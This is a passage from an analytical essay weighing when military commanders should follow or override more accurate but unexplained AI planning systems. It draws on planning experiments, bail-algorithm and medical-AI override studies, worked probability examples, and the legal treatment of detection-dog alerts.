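Even move 37 is easier to check than a military plan. Anyone who doubts the move can set up the same position, play a different one and have a program finish the game thousands of times. Nobody can replay a river crossing that way, or confirm the choice of crossing site as a biopsy confirms a diagnosis.

An army could call a system accurate if its forecasts come true. If the system gives each of 100 plans a 70 percent chance of success, and the army carries them out and about 70 succeed, those forecasts were good. But its forecasts for rejected plans remain untested. The system might correctly give the bend a 70 percent chance but give the road site 50 percent when the true figure is 80. It would then recommend the worse site for the brigade, and its record would not show the mistake.

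Ranking many plans creates another problem. Suppose ten plans each have a 50 percent chance of working, and the software's estimates are wrong by up to ten points in either direction. The top-ranked plan will be the one with the error most in its favor, and its score will probably be close to 60. A startling plan may therefore rank first because the software detected something the staff missed, or because it overestimated that plan more than the others. An army with results from enough similar battles would see that top-ranked plans succeed less often than their scores imply, but few armies will have those results.

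Experts could grade the plans instead, but they often disagree. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mission analysis, the stage when a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Four trained military planners graded ten of the models' briefs on narrow yes-or-no points, 190 judgements in all. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split two against two on 26 of the judgements. Planners would presumably disagree at least as much about which of two whole plans was better.

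Expert grading is also least useful for the plans that interest Simpson, because a panel that judges plans by accepted principles will mark down brilliant exceptions along with blunders. Go professionals who graded move 37 before the game continued would have given it a low mark.

### Who chose the goal

AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow win over an 89 percent chance of a crushing one. This does no harm in Go, because the margin doesn't affect the result. But a brigade with a 90 percent chance of getting across with half its vehicles is worse off than one with an 89 percent chance of getting across with nearly all of them, because it still has to fight on the other side. Simpson notes that the choice of what to optimise is a minor design decision in Go but is likely to matter greatly in real life.

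Some goals come from outside the headquarters. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes how British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether it should. A lawful strike might split a coalition or anger a government whose help will be needed for a peace settlement. No fixed rule settles such questions, and the answers can change during a campaign.

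A plan could go wrong in this way in one of MA-Bench's invented crises. American forces are protecting civilians in Cuba and have orders to prepare plans for regime change, which their political leaders have not approved. They have been told to keep the two missions visibly separate, so as not to support the accusation that the rescue is a pretext for invasion. A plan that combined them might use ships and troops more efficiently and score well on any military measure, yet ruin the operation politically. A commander has no duty to follow a plan because it better achieves a goal that nobody ordered.

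### Whether AI plans beat staff plans

The U.S. Air Force's DASH experiments are the best-known comparison. In three short sprints in 2025, software teams built planning tools and tried them alongside military operators. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, the tasks grew from working out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against a given target or unit in DASH-1, to matching weapons to targets in DASH-2, to generating whole courses of action in DASH-3.

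In DASH-2, the software planned far faster than people, but its plans were not clearly better, and some would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). They were errors like choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which a tired officer could easily miss. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* put the tools' accuracy on a par with people's and reported that in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. The two accounts are compatible because people make errors too.

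DASH-3 is the one that seems to show better plans, with the best tool scoring 97 percent and the human planners 48. But Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that "viable and tactically valid" essentially meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, so the scoring tested for gross errors.

Henley gives no figures for the other six teams' tools and does not report who the graders were or how many plans they marked. Everyone had received about 20 pages of briefing, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and had to solve the problems within an hour. Colonel Ohlund told Breaking Defense that people often forgot or misremembered the new material, while the best tools retained all of it. Perfect recall is an advantage in a headquarters, but a staff planning with its own weapons would already know their ranges. Lieutenant Ashley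 Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the tools' outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which supports using the tools as assistants but falls well short of a reason to obey them.

The series continued in 2026 with a better design. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured crews' runs without the new tools and then with them. Ohlund said the experimenters were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are much closer to the problems commanders face. The official account gives no scores for plan quality.

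MA-Bench measures quality in more detail, though at an earlier stage of planning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and checked the resulting briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer and 33 percent when the model had to infer it. Models did particularly badly at identifying the decisions the commander would later face. Most failures were omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent brief. Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

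These scores do not show that staffs do better. The planners in the study wrote no briefs of their own, because a brief can take a team a week or more, so nobody knows whether a good staff would score 50 percent or 90. In a smaller trial published in Small Wars Journal, 14 students did a mission analysis by the usual methods while an AI-assisted team did the same task. The AI-assisted approach was efficient and produced good written products, but it still needed human oversight. One brigade staff wrote for the Modern War Institute that it gave AI a minor role in developing courses of action and found it more useful for generating awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

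A contest with a winner would come closer to AlphaGo's match. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reported that the U.S. Marine Corps had scheduled one to run from December 2026 to April 2027. Military personnel, government civilians and contractors play simulated battles, involving drone swarms and carrier groups, against an AI that uses game theory to plan and adapt. If the AI keeps winning, the tournament will provide better evidence than any of the DASH results that a machine can out-plan people. But that evidence will come from a simulation, where software determines whether a missile hits, and from games against opponents who have had little time to study the AI.

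Simpson's condition is therefore reasonable, but no public evidence yet meets it. The DASH results support using planning tools, especially when time is short and someone has prepared the data. They do not show that a tool's plan is usually better than a competent staff's when the two plans differ on where to attack.

The institutions to which Simpson would move responsibility also have trouble finding out how an AI system will behave in service. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and assessed how well they suit agentic systems, which choose their own sources and tools and work through many steps. The Pentagon launched one such system, Agent Network, in June 2026 to offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues conclude that test results for agentic systems do not justify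 broad claims about their behaviour in service, but can support narrower claims that cover a limited set of missions and put an expiry date on the evidence. They reviewed only published methods, and classified programmes may do better.

They also describe two staffs who give the same problem to the same planning system and receive different plans, because small variations early in a long calculation grow. Neither staff has made a mistake, but a duty to follow the system's plan is hard to apply if running the system again would produce a different one.

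### The duty to justify an order

The case against Simpson starts from the view that giving reasons is part of a commander's job. Carroll's article in The Forge cites the Australian Defence Force's ethics doctrine, which expects leaders to be able to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the Australian public.

Subordinates have a special claim to reasons because they cannot refuse. Simpson uses the same fact to argue that commanders must put results ahead of explanations. But asking for reasons is the only recourse a tank crew has, whereas a patient who distrusts an unexplained treatment can leave. If the system had a good record, the commander could truthfully tell the crew that the system's plans had led to fewer deaths than the staff's. That is a real justification, and better than many that soldiers have received, but it does not explain why their tank has to go first, or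 why in this town.

Reasons also help people carry out the plan, which weakens Simpson's contrast between good outcomes and "softer" values such as explanation. If the tank is leading because the streets are empty, the first sight of enemy infantry means the plan has failed and the crew should pull back. A lieutenant who does not know the reason may take the infantry for ordinary resistance and push on. The artillery and the neighbouring units also need to know the purpose so they can adjust when something goes wrong. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for software that would produce such plans, calls for the software to show the phases at which a plan gains or loses an advantage and what may need adjusting.

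The tank example is also less opaque than Simpson's argument requires. Staff who cannot see inside the software can still ask what would have to be true for a tank to be the right choice. The streets would have to be clear and the enemy's positions unfinished, and a drone could check for both. If the drone found empty streets, the commander would have a reason to give the crew. Simpson's argument has its full force only when such checks are impossible or the staff cannot think of anything that would make the plan sensible.

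### Commanders who cannot explain themselves

In *I, Black Box*, Molly Kovite (2019) replies that this standard gives human commanders too much credit. In one experiment she describes, people memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean" with "moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. Asked why, they mentioned the box or their mother's shopping, but never the word pairs. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the picture of the other woman. Most did not notice, and readily explained why they preferred the woman they had rejected.

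Soldiers' explanations may be no better. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer, decided that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. He gave good reasons: an attack with only five missiles made no sense, the warning system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite suspects that this feeling influenced his decision more than the reasons did.

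Kovite's evidence shows that commanders often cannot explain how they reached a decision, so we cannot demand that software do so on the grounds that commanders can. The evidence is a much weaker objection to demanding justification, because other officers could check Petrov's reasons, such as whether the radar showed missiles, without knowing what had happened in his head. In the terms used for the river crossing, Petrov could supply an evidential basis even if his mechanistic explanation was wrong, while a bare score supplies neither. Kovite does not defend unexplained software either, and hopes that explainable AI will one day give more faithful accounts of its decisions than people do.

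The reasons people give can be false. In 2011 American soldiers in Afghanistan thought they saw men building a fighting position, at least one of them with a weapon slung across his back. Their commander authorised an air attack. The soldiers had actually seen girls cutting grass, and had mistaken their sickles for weapons. Kovite thinks that a week of daily attacks had primed the soldiers to see danger, and that a well-designed algorithm might have judged better. But the soldiers' claim was about things anyone could see, so a second look from another angle might have corrected it before the aircraft fired.

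## Overriding a more accurate adviser: a river crossing worked in numbers

If the boats must leave before dawn and no patrol can reach the bend in time, the commander has to choose between the system's judgement and the staff's without any new facts. The two track records then matter a great deal, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose the brigade would get across at one of the two sites and fail at the other. The system picks the right site with probability p, and the commander, who works from the staff's reasoning, picks it with probability q. Both probabilities would have to come from exercises.

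### Who is right when they disagree

Let S be the probability that only the system is right, C the probability that only the commander is right, and B the probability that both are right. The system is right either alone or together with the commander, so p = B + S. In the same way, q = B + C. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes B:

p − q = S − C

With only two sites, the commander and the system disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the probability of disagreement, D, is S + C. Among the disagreements, the system is right with probability S/D and the commander with probability C/D. The system's advantage is therefore:

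(S − C)/D = (p − q)/D

This holds whether or not the two tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes change how often they disagree, but when they disagree, the one with the better overall record is still more likely to be right.

Suppose p is 0.80 and q is 0.65, and assume for now that the errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to be wrong when the commander is. Then S is 0.80 × 0.35, or 0.28, and C is 0.65 × 0.20, or 0.13. The table shows the results for 100 crossings in this case and in a second case, where unfamiliar conditions cut p to 0.55.

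| Result in 100 crossings | p = 0.80 | p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52 | 36 |
| Only the system right | 28 | 19 |
| Only the commander right | 13 | 29 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 16 |

In the familiar conditions they disagree 41 times, and the system is right in 28 of those, or 68 percent. That is lower than its usual 80 percent, so the commander has some reason to trust the system less when it contradicts the staff. But the commander's own chance of being right falls much further, from 65 percent to 32.

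The system and the staff are unlikely to err independently, because they use the same maps and reports and a bad map will mislead both. If they disagreed in only 25 crossings out of 100, with the same p and q, the system would be right in 20 of the 25. These success rates allow at most 55 disagreements, and the system would then be right in 35 of them, or 64 percent. A commander who knows only the two records should follow the system in all of these cases.

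With p at 0.55, the system is right in only about 40 percent of disagreements, and the commander should usually refuse. When p is below q, the commander is more likely than the system to be right in a disagreement. But conditions that are hard for software are often hard for people too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model whose treatment advice was good overall but weaker in complex cases. Without its help in such cases, doctors chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions, or 47 percent. If an unfamiliar river cut the commander's q to 0.50 while p fell to 0.55, the system would still be right slightly more often than the commander when they disagreed.

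### Three grounds for an override

A commander who has a worse record than the system and nothing to add should follow the system. An override needs at least one of three grounds: knowledge about this case that the system lacks, a difference in how much harm each possible error would do, or doubt that p applies here.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of special knowledge in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, subject and introversion score to predict whether the professor will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 0.90. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation, even if it is excellent and no better one exists. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the equation, but this one almost rules out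 a trip to the cinema.

For the river crossing, a broken leg might be a report that the only track to the bend has collapsed, if the report is too recent to have reached the system. The steep, muddy far bank does not qualify. The system had the same maps, and the staff always consider bank conditions, so q already reflects how well they judge them. Treating the mud as a special reason to refuse would count it twice.

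A new fact can reverse the odds without being as decisive as a broken leg. With the first set of figures, the odds in a disagreement are 28 to 13 in favour of the system, or about 2.15 to 1. A new fact reverses them if it is more than 2.15 times as likely to turn up when the bend is the wrong site as when it is the right one. Suppose a scout hears engines above the bend, and would hear them 60 percent of the time if the bend were wrong but only 10 percent if it were right. The odds become 2.8 to 7.8, and the chance that the bend is the right site falls from 68 percent to 26 percent.

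Refusing can be the better choice even when the system is probably right, if wrongly following it would do much more harm than wrongly refusing it. If those harms are F and R respectively, refusing is better when 0.13 × F exceeds 0.28 × R, which means F must be more than about 2.15 times R. Suppose that failing at the bend would cause 300 casualties, because the vehicles would be stuck in mud with only one track leading out, while failing at the road site would cause 100. Following the system would then cause an average of 95 casualties per disagreement, and refusing would cause 68. The commander should therefore cross at the road site, even while believing that the bend is more likely to work.

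The same reasoning can also favour the system, for instance if the heavily defended road site is where a failure would kill the most people. F should not include the blame a commander expects for following a machine, because that would harm the commander's career and not the brigade.

Doubt about p needs to be substantial to justify refusal by itself. Suppose the commander suspects that this river lies outside the validated range, and that p there is 0.55 instead of 0.80. If q stays at 0.65 and the two errors are equally harmful, following remains the better choice until the commander thinks the suspicion is more than 60 percent likely to be right. A vague sense that this river is different does not meet that threshold, but it can strengthen another reason to refuse. At a 30 percent chance, the average p is 0.725, and refusing becomes the better choice once wrongly following does about 1.4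 times as much harm as wrongly refusing. The commander may also have good reason to doubt p before anyone sees the river, since a record of 16 successes in 20 exercises is compatible with a p below 0.65, and an enemy may have worked out how to defeat the system.

An explanation is useful to the extent that it adds to one of these grounds. Suppose the system starts reporting the date of the images behind each recommendation. It is right 90 percent of the time when the images are fresh, which they are in 75 percent of cases, and 50 percent of the time when they are old. Its overall record is still 80 percent. A commander who follows it on fresh images and relies on the staff otherwise will be right about 84 percent of the time, so knowing the date leads to almost four more correct decisions in every hundred crossings. An explanation that reveals how many casualties the system would accept to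 save an hour helps the commander weigh the costs. A paragraph about surprise that would be equally plausible whether the bend was right or wrong helps with none of the three grounds and should not change the decision.

### How overrides turn out

People allowed to override a formula tend to find too many exceptions. Meehl saw this danger and advised in 1957 that when a formula and a clinician disagree, the clinician should prevail if the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

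The broadest evidence comparing people with formulas is a meta-analysis that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000. They pooled 136 studies in which experts and a statistical rule predicted the same kind of outcome, mostly in medicine and psychology, such as a diagnosis or whether an offender would commit another crime. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in just under half of the studies and did about equally well in most of the others, while the experts clearly won in only eight. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although an interview is where one would expect to discover a broken leg. The studies mostly compared experts working alone with rules working alone, so they bear more on whether p exceeds q than on whether an expert who has seen the rule's answer knows when to reject it.

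*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies real overrides by bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode the recommendation 18 percent of the time. They detained 12 percent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 percent of those recommended for detention.

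Two problems make such overrides hard to judge. First, a detained defendant cannot miss court, so nobody observes whether detention was necessary. Because the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, Angelova and colleagues could use the more lenient judges' results to estimate what the other judges' detainees would have done if released. Second, a judge may release more people simply because they are more willing to take risks. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so any difference in results could come only from the choice of whom to release.

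The overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data, which suggests the difference came from information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

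This fits the first ground for an override well, since the judges who beat the algorithm seem to have had relevant information that it lacked. The algorithm was also transparent. Judges were trained in the scoring system and could see every factor in it, but most judges still overrode it badly.

If commanders resemble these judges, an army could not identify its best overriders by seniority, because the judges who overrode well had about as many years of experience as the others. It would have to record overrides and their results, which is much easier in a bail court than in a brigade that may cross two rivers in a campaign. The study also does not show that commanders would do as badly as judges. The algorithm's designers had built and tested it on defendants from the same city, so its p was unusually reliable.

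Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal soon after the vote. Misconduct by defendants changed little, so greater scrutiny did not make the judges better at using the advice. If commanders react to a likely inquiry in the same way, the threat of blame will change how often they follow the system without improving their judgment of when to follow it.

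Laboratory results are similar. In the preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right 75 percent of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Random overrides would have rejected correct advice three-quarters of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Even if every rejection of bad advice had led them to the right answer, they would have been right in about 64 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent if they had always followed the AI.

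Doctors using a language model have also scored lower than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to a model and 74 percent for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a newer trial found that AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat AI alone.

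Trials with written cases put the human at a disadvantage, though. The doctor and the model get the same facts, and there is no patient to examine, so the doctor has little chance of noticing a broken leg. A commander who has just walked the riverbank might add more than these doctors could, but we can't tell from the trials how much.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Explanations could improve these results if they showed people when the advice was wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions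 came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw an explanation of what the model had relied on.

With the standard model and its explanations, diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the participants' baseline, according to Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not restore it. The explanations should have helped, because they pointed to irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which is unrelated to why someone cannot breathe.

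The clinicians had a reason to doubt p and did not act on it. An intelligence officer might do better after a week's training in what to look for, or worse at four in the morning. The experiment included no such training, and no real patient's life was at risk.

An adviser's good record can lead people to accept its errors when conditions change. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and an error rate of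 12 in 40 may be much higher than that of a product in use. Still, a commander whose system has performed well in ten exercises is in much the same position as those radiologists after the tenth mammogram.

Trials published in 2026 offer stronger evidence that explanations improve overall accuracy than that they help people catch mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI help. The others saw only a language model's diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

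Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30 percent of the time when it came with reasoning, and between 25 and 31 percent when it came without. They did worst with the list of five, following its wrong first choice at least 63 percent of the time. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, since the model was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 percent when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though few informative cases remained.

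In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants followed 68 percent of correct advice with the plainest display and 77 percent with the richest. But they also rejected less of the incorrect advice, 35 percent instead of 44. The richer display made them more likely to follow advice, right or wrong, which helps if the adviser is usually right but is dangerous if an enemy has just made its advice wrong.

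Sources might help more than reasoning, because a reader can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a dermatology assistant called CORA that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

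The sources did carry information about p. CORA answered 93 percent of the questions correctly when most of the physicians judging them found at least one source that supported its answer, and 66 percent of the others. But physicians trusted apparent support too much. When they had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These samples are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random, so the misleading cases may also have been harder.

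In 219 decisions from the same data, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them, or 78 percent. The physicians rejected its correct answer 61 times and its wrong answer 31 times. If they had always followed CORA, they would have been right in about 87 percent of all decisions, almost five percentage points more than when they were free to reject its advice.

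For a commander, the results from the cases with misleading sources are the most worrying. A drone photograph of empty gun positions can be genuine but out of date. The dermatologists could only check whether a source agreed with the recommendation, which is a weaker check than finding out whether the source is still true.

Some experiments find that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. In its experiments, people worked through mazes with a simulated AI, and they relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze themselves.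 A highlighted path through a difficult maze makes checking easier in this way, but a heat map on a brain scan mostly does not, because the reader still has to interpret the scan. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that an AI prediction raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and that adding a heat map raised it only to 88.5 percent, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

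None of these experiments tested military officers. A 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer to the subject. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. That is a reason to train officers beyond a short introduction. But the participants were members of the public, their task had a right answer, and no one's life depended on their choices.

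## Detection dogs: a tested record accepted in place of reasons

Police officers and soldiers already rely on detection dogs, which cannot give reasons. A detection dog learns to sit, lie down or bark when it smells drugs or explosives, a response called an alert. The dog cannot tell its handler what it smelled, how strong the scent was or whether something else confused it. The handler sees only the alert and has to decide whether to search.

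Handlers trust alerts because they have watched the dog succeed and fail many times. In training, someone hides drugs or explosives in some cars and leaves others empty, so the handler soon finds out whether the dog was right. Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the field*, surveyed American bomb-dog handlers and found that 90 percent trained for more than four hours a week and 92 percent had to get their dogs certified. Handlers also learn to read the small changes in behaviour that come before an alert. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, found that these changes are informative. When professional teams missed a hidden target, the dog had still sniffed at it about nine and a half seconds longer than at a similar spot nearby.

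This knowledge doesn't transfer easily. One handler told Sucher and colleagues that a dog, unlike a gun, does not work the same way for everyone. *You Are Not My Handler!* reports that nine dogs detected fewer targets when working with an unfamiliar handler, and three of them detected none. Their success rates therefore depended on the handler as well as the dog. Similarly, a planning tool that did well in a trial with its developers' help may do worse when a brigade staff has to run it alone.

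### Florida v. Harris

In June 2006 William Wheetley, a Florida police officer, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and breathing fast, had an open can of beer and refused to allow a search. Wheetley walked a German shepherd called Aldo around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped the truck again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, but this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

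The search required probable cause, which the US Supreme Court describes as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that training and certification alone could not show that a dog's alert met this standard. It also required field records, including how often the dog had alerted when officers found no drugs. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests, so under this rule Aldo's alerts could never have justified a search.

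In 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, says that field records can mislead in both directions. If a dog misses drugs in a car, nobody searches the car or discovers the mistake. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be well hidden, or the dog may have smelled residue from drugs no longer there. Harris regularly made and used methamphetamine, and had probably left its smell on the door handle. In a controlled test, the examiners know where the drugs are, so they can tell whether the dog is right.

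The Court therefore held that a judge may presume an alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog in a controlled test, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. Defendants can still argue that the test was too easy, that the handler prompted the dog or that the dog and handler were working in unfamiliar conditions. Aldo's certificate had expired, but his training records were good and Harris's lawyer had not challenged them at trial.

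The Court's position is close to London's on medical AI and to computational reliabilism, since all three accept a tested success rate in place of an explanation of how the adviser works. But London wants audits to continue after a hospital adopts a system, whereas the Court gave field results only a minor role. Kagan's objection is a good reason not to require complete field records in every case, but a weaker reason for a police force not to keep them, because a series of unexplained false alerts may be the first sign that a dog's performance has declined.

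A controlled test also cannot show how often alerts will be right on the road, because that depends on what share of cars contain drugs. Suppose a dog alerts to 90 percent of cars with drugs and 10 percent of cars without. If one car in ten contains drugs, then among 1,000 cars the dog will alert correctly to 90 and wrongly to 90, so half its alerts will be right. If only one car in a hundred contains drugs, the same certified dog will alert correctly to 9 and wrongly to 99, so only about 8 percent of its alerts will be right. An officer who has stopped a shaking driver may be closer to the first case, while someone screening every car at a festival is probably closer to the second.

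The ruling also concerns a fairly limited use of force. An alert allows an officer to search a truck, and a mistake delays the driver and invades their privacy. A mistaken attack kills people, and the law sets separate conditions for attacks.

### What a certificate is worth

The Court's presumption depends on the quality of the tests behind the certificates. *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) tried out a demanding national standard on 56 working bomb-dog teams at three American sites. To pass, a team had to find 90 percent of the targets with a false-alert rate below 10 percent. None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day passed. The best team found 88 percent, with a false-alert rate of 6 percent, while 46 teams found less than 70 percent.

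The dogs were not necessarily bad, since four of the six explosives are hard to obtain, so many teams had probably practised little with them, and some of the searches took place in great heat. Teams that did well on the standard test also tended to do well in more realistic searches, which supports the Court's confidence in controlled testing. But a team can evidently hold a certificate from one organisation and fail another's test.

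The tests also showed that a team's record can apply to only a narrow range of conditions. At one site, where the researchers taped the boxes shut, teams found one of the explosives in only 5 percent of attempts on the first day, then 67 percent on the second. At another site, where the boxes were closed without tape, the first-day figure was 70 percent. Many handlers said they did not normally train with sealed boxes, although a bomber would presumably seal one. The review *Canine Olfaction* describes a study of dogs trained to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When tested on four explosive mixtures containing it, 87 percent of the dogs missed at least one.

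Handlers could discover these weaknesses without any account of what happens in a dog's brain. Someone had to think of taping the boxes.

### When the dog returns the handler's own guess

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested whether handlers' expectations affect search results. They took 18 certified drug and bomb-dog teams to a church that none had visited. They told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the location of a scent in two of them. No room contained drugs or explosives. One room had only the paper, one had hidden sausages and tennis balls to attract the dogs, one had both, and one had neither.

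Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches. According to AviationPros, only 21 ended without an alert. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but more searches correctly ended without an alert in the rooms without paper. In the rooms with paper, the alerts clustered around it. The paper, which meant something only to the humans, influenced where the alerts occurred more than the sausages and tennis balls did.

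Lit, a former dog handler, compared the result to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed able to count but was responding to tiny movements by its trainer and other observers (UC Davis, 2011). The dogs may have responded to their handlers in the same way, or the handlers may have reported alerts when the dogs were only sniffing. In both cases, the handler's expectation was mistaken for the dog's independent judgement. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the observers recorded what the handlers reported and did not analyse the dogs' behaviour.

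DeChant and colleagues later found no such effect on false alerts, but their test was milder. They had 59 teams search three rooms, the last of which was empty, and told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets in total. The informed handlers reported about as many false alerts in the empty room as the others did. However, nobody had deceived the handlers, and the two groups reported similar expectations about that room. Eight amateur handlers in the informed group found both targets in the first two rooms and so had every reason to know that the third was empty, but two of them still reported an alert there.

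According to animallaw.info, American courts have generally rejected claims that a handler prompted a dog to alert, sometimes because only the handler may be able to tell whether the dog has alerted. This makes prompting hard to expose, since the handler whose expectation may have caused the alert is also the main witness to it.

A brigade's decision-support system could repeat its users' views in a similar way. Suppose an intelligence officer reports that the enemy has few troops at the bend, and the system uses that report to recommend the bend. A commander who takes the recommendation as independent confirmation of the officer's view counts the same opinion twice. Researchers who test dogs try to prevent handlers from influencing them. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, for example, the handlers did not know where the target was and turned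 their backs while the dog searched. The staff could run the system again without the officer's assessment to see whether it still recommends the bend.

### Wood's case for handlers

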